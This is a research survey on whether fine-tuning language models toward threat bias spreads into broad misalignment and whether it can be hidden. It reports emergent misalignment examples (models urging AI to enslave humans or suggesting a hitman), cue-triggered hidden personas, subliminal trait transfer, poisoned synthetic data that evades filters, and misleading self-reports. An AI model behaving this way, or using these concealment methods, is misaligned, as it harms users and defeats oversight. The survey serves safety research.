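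Milano and Marocco acknowledge other limits. No clinician checked the data, which may reflect a language model's stereotypes of mental illness. They also didn't try to reverse the bias or examine the models' internals. They defend not examining the internals by comparing their approach to psychology, where researchers routinely infer a hidden condition from behaviour. That is reasonable for describing what the models do, but it is weak support for their stronger claim that training "fundamentally shifted" the models' priors (their starting assumptions about the world), because a rule applied only to the final choice of words might produce similar outputs.

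Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, report internal structures that resemble networks of symptoms and are denser in larger models. They studied unaltered models, so their work doesn't show what fine-tuning on suspicious choices changes.

I still conclude that fine-tuning on 1,000 multiple-choice examples was enough to make two models strongly favour threatening answers to related questions, and that in Qwen this was clearly more than general negativity.

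The training also changed how the models completed open sentences, though ten prompts are too few to show how broad the change was. Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet. The most similar study, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models on questionnaire items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rather than threat bias.

Later work on other dispositions makes the general result more believable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to give unsafe or flattering answers on a single topic. The behaviour carried over to topics not in the training data, and its rate on a new topic closely tracked its rate on the original one. Another model judged the written answers, so the finding doesn't depend on option probabilities.

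### Fine-tuning compared with role-play

Milano and Marocco also told the original Qwen to act paranoid. Its performance was superficial. It reminded the user that it was an AI and was not really experiencing paranoia, and it often ended by urging the user to seek professional help. The paranoid version did neither. When the researchers asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who had been giving it the silent treatment and friends who were spreading rumours.

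They conclude that the fine-tuned model was not performing a role. But a language model has no boss, so the model was answering as an invented person. Like the prompted model, it expressed a persona, but it did so by default and without disclaimers. The comparison also consists of only a few examples, with no scores for the prompted model, and a more elaborate prompt might have produced a better performance.

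Prompts may fall short, however. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a model that simulates depressed clients so that counsellors can practise. Its developers argue that general-purpose models learn to be positive, supportive and safe, which limits how well they can imitate depressed speech even with careful prompts. They used fine-tuning to get past that limit.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of the two methods in *Open Character Training*, though none of their personas was paranoid. They used fine-tuning, prompting and steering to give three small open models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. The models then answered 500 prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play, worded in eight different ways. The researchers used a separate classifier to identify the persona from each answer. Prompted models often reverted to the ordinary helpful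 assistant. Fine-tuned personas were the easiest to recognise on average, while steering worked well in two of the models and poorly in the third, Qwen.

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether a fine-tuned persona would return after an ordinary answer. The original model answered first, and the fine-tuned model then continued when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 to 0.95, so the persona usually came back. After only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.66 to 0.84. The second stage used 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked to itself in character. Milano and Marocco's training was far more limited, and the bias it produced might be less likely to return in the same test.

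Prompted personas also fade during long conversations, even when the instruction remains in the context. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models' answers to personality questions drifted away from the character and towards those the same model gave without a role. The drift was greater when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked the character about itself. Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the instruction was never cut off.

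Fine-tuned personas seem more stable than prompted ones, but the evidence is mixed. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long public meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. The average change over a simulation was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. In some cases the fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on, possibly because the growing transcript looked more and more like the training data. A threat bias could strengthen in the same way, as each suspicious answer makes the conversation more like its training examples, or it could weaken over a long run of ordinary requests. Milano and Marocco's tests were too short to show which happens.

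## Does the bias spread to other behaviour, and why?

A model trained to suspect the neighbour might also start to lie, recommend crimes or approve of cruelty. No known study shows a threat bias spreading into such broad misbehaviour. But models given other harmful dispositions often behave differently in areas far outside their training data, and nearly all the evidence on spread comes from these models.

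### Antisocial traits from questionnaires

The traits closest to threat bias in this research are the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (a grandiose view of oneself) and psychopathy (little feeling for others). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires that measure these traits in people. Each example paired one statement with strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever gave the higher score. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements, and a combined set for all three traits had about 140. The researchers also trained versions on the opposite answers, making eight versions of each model and 56 in all.

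The researchers then gave the models a different Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no statements with the training sets. All the dark versions scored well above the unmodified models. They also gave the models 20 moral dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them the harm would serve a greater good, so a strict rule against harm and a weighing of consequences give different answers. In the other ten, the harm is wrong by both standards. The models also played a money game in which they sent messages to another player. In three rounds a lie would profit the model at the other player's expense, and in three the truth would help the other player at little or no cost to the model.

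| Version | Endorsed harm that both standards reject | Endorsed harm where the standards conflict | Lies for profit (out of 3) | Helpful truths (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Combined | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

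The combined version was about twice as likely as the unmodified models to endorse harm that both standards reject. Its rate of lying changed less, and it told the helpful truth almost as often as before.

The lying result is also fairly close to the training data. The Machiavellian set taught models to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught, and to disagree with the statement that there is no excuse for lying. The dilemmas are further from the training data, because nothing in that set was about whether to injure one person to save others.

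Some of the Machiavellian statements come close to a threat bias. The models learned to agree that complete trust is asking for trouble, and that other people are always planning to exploit them. The Machiavellian set produced the largest rise in endorsement of harm that both standards reject. But the set also included statements about cheating and power, so the experiment can't show the effect of suspicion alone.

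There are other reasons to be cautious about Lulla and colleagues' results. Their system prompt described the model as a research tool for simulating personality profiles, so part of the shift may be compliance with that description. They also had no version trained on random answers, the control that cast doubt on some of Milano and Marocco's figures. They report that their fine-tuned models were worse at following instructions in general because the models had adapted too closely to the short answers used in training.

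### From insecure code to broad harm

The best-known example of spread began with computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no comment disclosing it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

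To measure it, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another model judge the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and close to zero for weaker models. These figures depend on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The figures also depend on the choice of judge, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes.

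The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues trained a second group of models to comply with such requests. These models complied, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment therefore involves more than refusing less often.

Two further controls suggest what causes the spread. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, so the coding format alone is not the cause. Models also behaved normally when trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The request changes the implied intent, because an assistant that supplies flawed code when asked is being helpful, while one that slips it into a working program is malicious or careless. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up on the intent behind the examples.

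That explanation has less support in smaller models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Versions trained on the unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the requested flaws did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Calculations for the first training step showed that the unrequested flaws did push the model more strongly towards misaligned answers, but only by about 7%, and this difference was not visible in the answers by the end of training.

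Training data can also lead a model to give misaligned answers even when the data contains no harmful content. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers, which often included figures with dark associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had a format similar to the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

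### The persona account

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already simulate. The persona selection model is a general version of this idea. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems during pretraining, its long first stage of training on a huge body of text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on unusual answers then shifts the model towards the persona that best fits them.

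A small calculation shows why this would make a narrow lesson spread. Suppose that a model's answer *y* to a text *x* is a mixture of what several characters would write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k s_k\, P_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of character *k*. If training treated a set of examples *D* as evidence about who is writing, it would update each share according to how probable the character makes those examples:

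$$s_k' = \frac{s_k\, P_k(D)}{\sum_j s_j\, P_j(D)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a careful programmer starts with a share of 99.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. Given an ordinary request, the careful programmer writes flawed code 5% of the time and the malicious one 80%, so each flawed answer multiplies the malicious programmer's odds by 16. After three such answers, the malicious programmer's share is about 80%, and the same character also answers questions on other subjects, such as husbands. If the user had asked for the flaw, both programmers would have supplied it equally often, and the shares would not have changed.

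Real training changes billions of numbers in small steps and doesn't calculate these shares. The formulas only express what the persona account predicts, including the result with requested flaws.

Nadaf describes a rival explanation, in which the bad behaviour spreads as a by-product of training, because some of the changes that help a model write bad code also happen to affect its advice on medicine or marriage. The two explanations differ on whether bad code and bad advice were already connected before fine-tuning, and researchers can look for such a connection inside the model.

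### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it at OpenAI by model diffing, which means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. The activations themselves are hard to read, because any one of them may take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a long list of activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

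$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ represents a feature, $a_i$ is the feature's strength on the current text, and $b$ is a constant. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. The collection for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm, but this isn't guaranteed.

The team first ran the original and the fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and recorded the average strength of every feature in each model.

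Next they ranked the features by how much their strength had increased:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{ fine-tuned}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ original}}$$

The first 1,000 became candidates. A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so in the third step the researchers steered the original model towards each candidate to see whether its answers became misaligned. They also steered the misaligned models away from each candidate to see whether their answers improved. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

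Wang and colleagues interpreted the features only at this point, by reading the texts that activated each one most. The strongest, number 10 in the ranking, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, and steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its increase after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in their collection from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

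Two other findings fit the persona account, both from an experiment in which the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards for bad answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". The training also made the model broadly misaligned, even though the reward for each answer was a single number, which carries far less information than a full example of how to behave. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is therefore easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

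The features had different effects, however. Steering towards the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which rose with a feature for sarcasm and satire. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also differed in which features rose and in how they misbehaved. So "the misaligned persona" is a convenient label for a group of related changes.

None of the ten features concerned fear or suspicion, but GPT-4o may still have such a feature. The researchers kept only features that produced malicious or illegal answers, so they would have discarded one that merely made the model distrust neighbours. Someone could run the same four steps on Milano and Marocco's paranoid models and rank the features by their effect on ambiguous scenes, but nobody appears to have done so.

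### Were the characters there beforehand?

Later studies support the claim that models represent character traits long before anyone fine-tunes them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. The researchers had each copy continue stories about a character who was evil, flattering, rude or humorous, and about one with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction for each trait.

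Usable trait directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. They changed a good deal afterwards. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final directions was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Traits also developed at different speeds. Evil reached its full effect early, whereas humour had barely appeared by the end. A second open model gave similar results. Nobody has traced suspicion in this way, and these results show only that trait directions exist, not that fine-tuning uses them.

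Nadaf tested that link more directly by having a model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for coding, medicine, finance and sports, and found four main directions for each subject. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 expected for random sets.

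Nadaf then added the shared directions to the activations of a model that had never received any bad training. As their strength increased, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while nearly all answers remained coherent. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Blocking the directions throughout training on bad advice prevented broad misalignment altogether, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice.

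These results favour the persona account over the by-product account, because the directions existed before the bad training and could cause the broad behaviour. But they come from one moderately sized model. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only about a third, so other changes may cause much of the behaviour once it has formed. We can also infer little about suspicious speakers from the contrast between reckless and cautious ones, because suspicious speakers are often very cautious.

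In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the sparse autoencoder method on four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They trained one version of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two excludes changes caused by the subject alone. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

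In all four models, training on the harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreak" characters (personas that users invent to get around a model's restrictions). It weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's own identity. The weakened features matter for a threat bias too, because a frightened user needs empathy and crisis support. It is unknown whether training on hostile readings would weaken them.

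Steering again showed that some of these features affect behaviour. Steering with the strongest, a jailbreak persona in Google's Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training of the same model. Only 25 of the 126 features the researchers had selected as promising caused any coherent misalignment. How much a feature had risen during training did not predict how well it worked for steering, and most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with harm. A persona feature can therefore cause misalignment without accounting for everything that training changed.

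### What kind of data makes the change spread?

Fine-tuning on human-written texts about villains produced few misaligned answers, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply bring out characters learned in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found villains, domination and cynical mockery. They reformatted these texts as answers to users and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Misaligned answers never exceeded 4.6%, and the models that gave the most were also often incoherent.

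Training worked better when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Misalignment then reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the pages were chosen at random. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that a question with a model-written answer does this more efficiently than a web page. However, *Story Imprinting* reports that assistants absorb traits from stories about human characters who resemble them.

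Removing bad characters from pretraining data may not prevent the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on filtered data and one given extra examples of aligned behaviour. All four, including those that had behaved better beforehand, became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets.

Another possible cause is training a model to give answers that conflict with what it has already learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions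 rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, and the model lost little general ability.

The researchers measured the model's "belief" by the probability it gave to each answer in a multiple-choice question, and by a linear probe for truth. After training, the model wrote the false answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

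Very wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in many ways, so the study also included a closer comparison using 12 recent news events. Models were taught a false outcome for each event, using two kinds of data. One kind came from a model told to assert the false outcome, and the other came from a model given a coherent account of a world where it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and models trained on it generally represented the false outcome as more true. The two datasets also differed in wording, so belief may not fully explain the difference in misalignment.

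This partly fits the persona account, since a character who asserts what it doesn't believe is a liar, and the internal traits that rose most in the first experiment were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. But measuring the training data along trait directions could not predict which version of a false outcome would cause more misalignment, so the persona account is better at explaining the result afterwards than at predicting it.

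A hostile reading of an ambiguous event (for example, that a neighbour is keeping watch) may be true, but the original model would normally give it a low probability. If the bias spreads because the training answers are inconsistent with the original model's usual answers, training on far-fetched hostile readings should affect other behaviour more than training on plausible ones. This prediction has not been tested.

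### One character or several?

Calling the result a persona suggests that the model now acts as one consistent character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found models that fit this description, but also others that behaved harmfully while describing themselves as aligned. This mismatch matters for threat bias because Milano and Marocco relied heavily on self-report questionnaires. A model could describe itself as trusting and still read hostility into other people's messages, or the reverse.

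*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training, besides shifting a model from one character to another, may weaken its general ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Some apparently villainous answers would then come from a model that has partly lost the ability to play any role consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still treats the reason for the broad spread as an open question.

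### Spread and specificity

However, in the one direct study of threat bias, the paranoid Qwen model did not become generally depressed. Training had much less specific effects on the Dark Triad models. Even the versions trained on narcissism or psychopathy scored highest on Machiavellianism, and every dark version's scores rose on all three traits.

The persona account can explain both results. It predicts that a change will spread to whatever else the strengthened character would do. People who manipulate others are often callous and vain as well, in life and in fiction, so training on one of these traits should raise the others. A suspicious character need not be hopeless and has no particular reason to praise dictators, so training on suspicion need not raise either trait. But because the account can explain either result, it is weak support for a prediction about the next model unless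 someone works out in advance which traits belong together.

A model with a threat bias is most likely to also become accusatory, secretive and retaliatory. Children who see hostile intent in others are somewhat more aggressive, and a model trained on human writing could have learned the same association. Milano and Marocco's paranoia data also contained responses to the supposed threat, with labels such as "accuse", "monitor" and "secrecy", so a model trained on that data is repeating its training if it accuses a colleague. Lying to the colleague, or giving the user dangerous medical advice, would be evidence that the bias had spread.

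The two lines of research also differ in what they measured. Milano and Marocco compared one set of symptoms with another, mostly through the probabilities of fixed answers, while Betley and colleagues judged freely written answers for harm. A model could keep paranoia separate from depression and still give more harmful advice, so the specificity result does not rule out emergent misalignment.

The intent behind the examples gives some reason to expect less spread to other behaviour than from training on insecure code or bad medical advice. Those harm the person who asked, whereas someone who wrongly warns a user about a neighbour may be trying to protect them. On the persona account, such warnings should strengthen an anxious character more than a malicious one. This reasoning would not apply to training a model to claim that the user deserves the neighbours' hostility.

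An experiment with existing tools could settle much of this. Researchers would train one model only on hostile readings, without accusations or other actions, and train matched versions on benign and random readings. They would then test all three on the ambiguous scenes, the moral dilemmas, the lying game and Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions. If only the first model's answers about the scenes changed, the bias would be narrow. If that model also lied more and endorsed more harm than both controls, learning suspicion alone would be enough to start the wider change.

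## Can the bias be hidden?

A threat bias could escape notice because it appears only in certain contexts, because the training data that produced it looked harmless, or because the model doesn't report it when asked. Researchers have studied each possibility with other dispositions, such as a love of owls and a prejudice against Muslims. Nobody appears to have tried to hide a general threat bias.

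### A persona that appears on a cue

A model can pass ordinary tests and still have a persona that appears only in response to a particular cue. Betley and colleagues built such a model for a December 2025 paper on "weird generalization", summarised in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. One answer named Wagner as a favourite composer, which is true of many people. The 90 questions also shared an unusual instruction about the format of the answer. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt contained the formatting instruction, it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

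Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training. With the formatting instruction, their models gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for their own, and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time to the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study. The instruction often had no visible effect, so even a tester who happened to use it might see nothing wrong at first.

The persona account helps explain how individually harmless answers can together lead a model to adopt a harmful persona. Suppose each answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from Hitler as from the ordinary assistant. If the answers are independent, 90 of them multiply the odds in favour of Hitler by 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million. A person who checks the examples one at a time sees only the factor of 1.2. The ordinary examples lack the special format, so the model can fit all the data by changing its behaviour only where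 the format appears.

Conditional misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can persist after common attempts to remove it. A threat bias could depend on a cue in the same way. If every biased training example had the layout of a company's incident reports, the model might judge the psychologists' ambiguous scenes normally and show the bias only when a prompt has that layout.

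### Traits carried by unrelated data

Many developers now train models on text written by other models. Such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, devised by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned only on those numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal more often.

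Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction works much like steering, because it shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention owls in a conversation about animals, and also makes it slightly more likely to produce some numbers, for no reason a person could recognise. A student can learn to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's change along the direction it had learned, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

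Their explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the corresponding direction to Qwen's activations did not change its preferences, and those preferences did not pass to student models either. In Wu and Shi's study, steering Gemma towards malice raised its ratings of hostile motives, so a threat bias might also transfer, but nobody has tested this.

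Subliminal learning usually fails between different models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues think the pattern in the numbers depends on how a particular model represents the trait. In their tests, a model's own direction helped it predict numbers it had produced under the trait instruction, but OLMo's direction made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

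The effect is fragile even within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same system prompt as during training, but in only 13% without one. The baseline was 9%.

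These limits don't make unrelated data safe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that selects examples from existing preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. This method's effects do carry over to different student models.

Training on unrelated data can also pass on a behavior that a cue triggers. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the written numbers.

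It is less clear what a student inherits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour often increased the student's preference for similar colours too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that liked something, so the results can't show whether the student acquired the liking or only the concept. A student of a suspicious teacher might therefore mention danger more often without judging ambiguous behaviour more harshly.

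### A prejudice carried by stories and code

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested data closer to what developers use. The researchers told a teacher model to assume a stereotype, such as that Muslims are dangerous, while it wrote stories or code. They then filtered out examples that mentioned the group, even indirectly, and used the rest to fine-tune three models with seven or eight billion weights each.

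They tested the models on ambiguous questions from the BBQ stereotype benchmark, such as who is likely to have planted a bomb. The story never gives enough information, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

$$\text{score} = \beta \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100$$

where *β* measures how strongly the model favours the stereotyped answer. A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. The table shows how much each score rose above that of the original model.

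| Stereotype | Llama, stories | Mistral, stories | OLMo, stories | Llama, code | Mistral, code | OLMo, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Black people are athletic | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Men are better leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

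Nearly all of these figures are each model's peak during training, so typical values are lower. After three passes through the stories, the rise for Muslims was 31.7 in Llama, 35.4 in Mistral and 22.0 in OLMo. Training on mathematical data had almost no effect on any stereotype, and the largest rise was 2.5.

The stereotype about Muslims comes closest to a threat bias, because it makes a model see danger in one group's ambiguous behaviour. But the average score for other religious groups changed by only −3.0 to 5.0 points, so the models had become prejudiced against Muslims rather than suspicious of people in general.

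The method also worked far better in some directions than in others. The share of free-form answers that a judging model called biased rose by 26.4 percentage points when the teacher assumed that Muslims were dangerous, but by only 2.4 when it assumed they were safe. This gap suggests that the data mostly strengthens associations the model already has, although Cho and colleagues argue that it injects a new bias and does not merely expose an old one. A general threat bias might be easier to induce for the same reason, since human writing contains plenty of suspicion.

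The attack also depended on a teacher whose safety training the researchers had already weakened, since data from an ordinary teacher slightly reduced bias. It was less effective when the data came from a different model family. Averaged over the four stereotypes, Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with data from Llama.

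Llama's large rise is surprising, because Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 when the data consisted of numbers. Stories may carry more information than numbers, such as a menacing tone that remains after every mention of the group is removed. But tone alone would not explain why the score rose for Muslims and hardly at all for other religions.

Cho and colleagues also report that general ability barely changed, so ordinary capability tests would not reveal the bias. They give the changes as about 0.1 percentage points or less. But two of the three changes on GSM8K, a maths test with 1,319 questions, amount to less than one question. Unless the figures are averages over several models, they may be fractions rather than percentage points, in which case Llama lost 12 points on the science test ARC, not 0.12.

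Statistical analysis detected the bias better than readers did. A check for the specific stereotype flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but someone has to suspect that stereotype before they can check for it.

### Asking the model about itself

The simplest check is to ask a model whether it has become suspicious, and some fine-tuned models can describe such changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a very small adapter is enough to produce such self-descriptions.

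In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested how misaligned models describe themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harm was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

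However, retraining lowered the self-ratings more than it lowered measured harm. For the trivia models, average measured harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a 0-to-1 scale, while self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller model sizes. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the smaller models were largely repaired.

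Those questions also named the trait, for instance by offering "harmless" and "harmful" as answers. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to ask more openly, and models then do much worse. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models of three sizes unusual behaviours, then asked the models general questions about how they behave. The models described the behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. Adding an adapter trained to draw out these descriptions raised the figure to 77% in the largest model. But such adapters also often led models to report behaviours they didn't have.

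*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to unplanned changes. The study used 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, and its adapters worked to some extent on models and types of harm absent from the training data. The tests measured models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a threat bias might not affect.

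Ordinary models are poor at predicting their own behaviour too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with measured rates. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when a model saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself gave 0.28. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 0.15 lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general.

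Blandfort and Pawar compared the same model in different situations, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues compared a model before and after retraining, so both results can hold. A self-rating may reflect a large change in a model's character without showing where the model will misbehave.

One likely reason a model's self-reports are weak evidence about its bias is that a bias is a rate over many inputs, and no single calculation inside the model contains that rate. When a user asks "Are you suspicious?", the model produces a likely answer, and training on ambiguous scenes does nothing to make that answer accurate. Someone can also train a model to deny a behaviour.

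The paranoid models in Milano and Marocco's study scored high on questionnaires, but agreeing that other people are plotting is an example of the bias, so the scores are not evidence of self-knowledge either. To report the bias, a model would have to answer that it sees more hostility than the evidence supports, and the same training has altered how it interprets evidence.

### When the fault looks like caution

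A threat bias may not need hiding, because its output can pass for good advice. No known study has tested this. Other kinds of misalignment can be easier to spot, since an answer proposing that AI should enslave humans is plainly wrong. A biased answer might say that the neighbour's behaviour is probably nothing to worry about, but that the user should note the time and check the locks, which is advice that careful people also give.

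A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model is biased. Suppose the original model warns users about 10% of harmless events and the biased one about 30%. One warning then only triples the odds that the model is biased. By contrast, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the insecure-code study, so one such answer is almost conclusive evidence of misalignment.

Automated judges may even give biased answers higher scores. Vaugrante and colleagues instructed their judging model to give the best score to safe answers that, on sensitive topics, challenge harmful assumptions or provide "appropriate context or caution". A needless warning could easily earn that score, especially if the biased model also wrote out respectable reasons for it.

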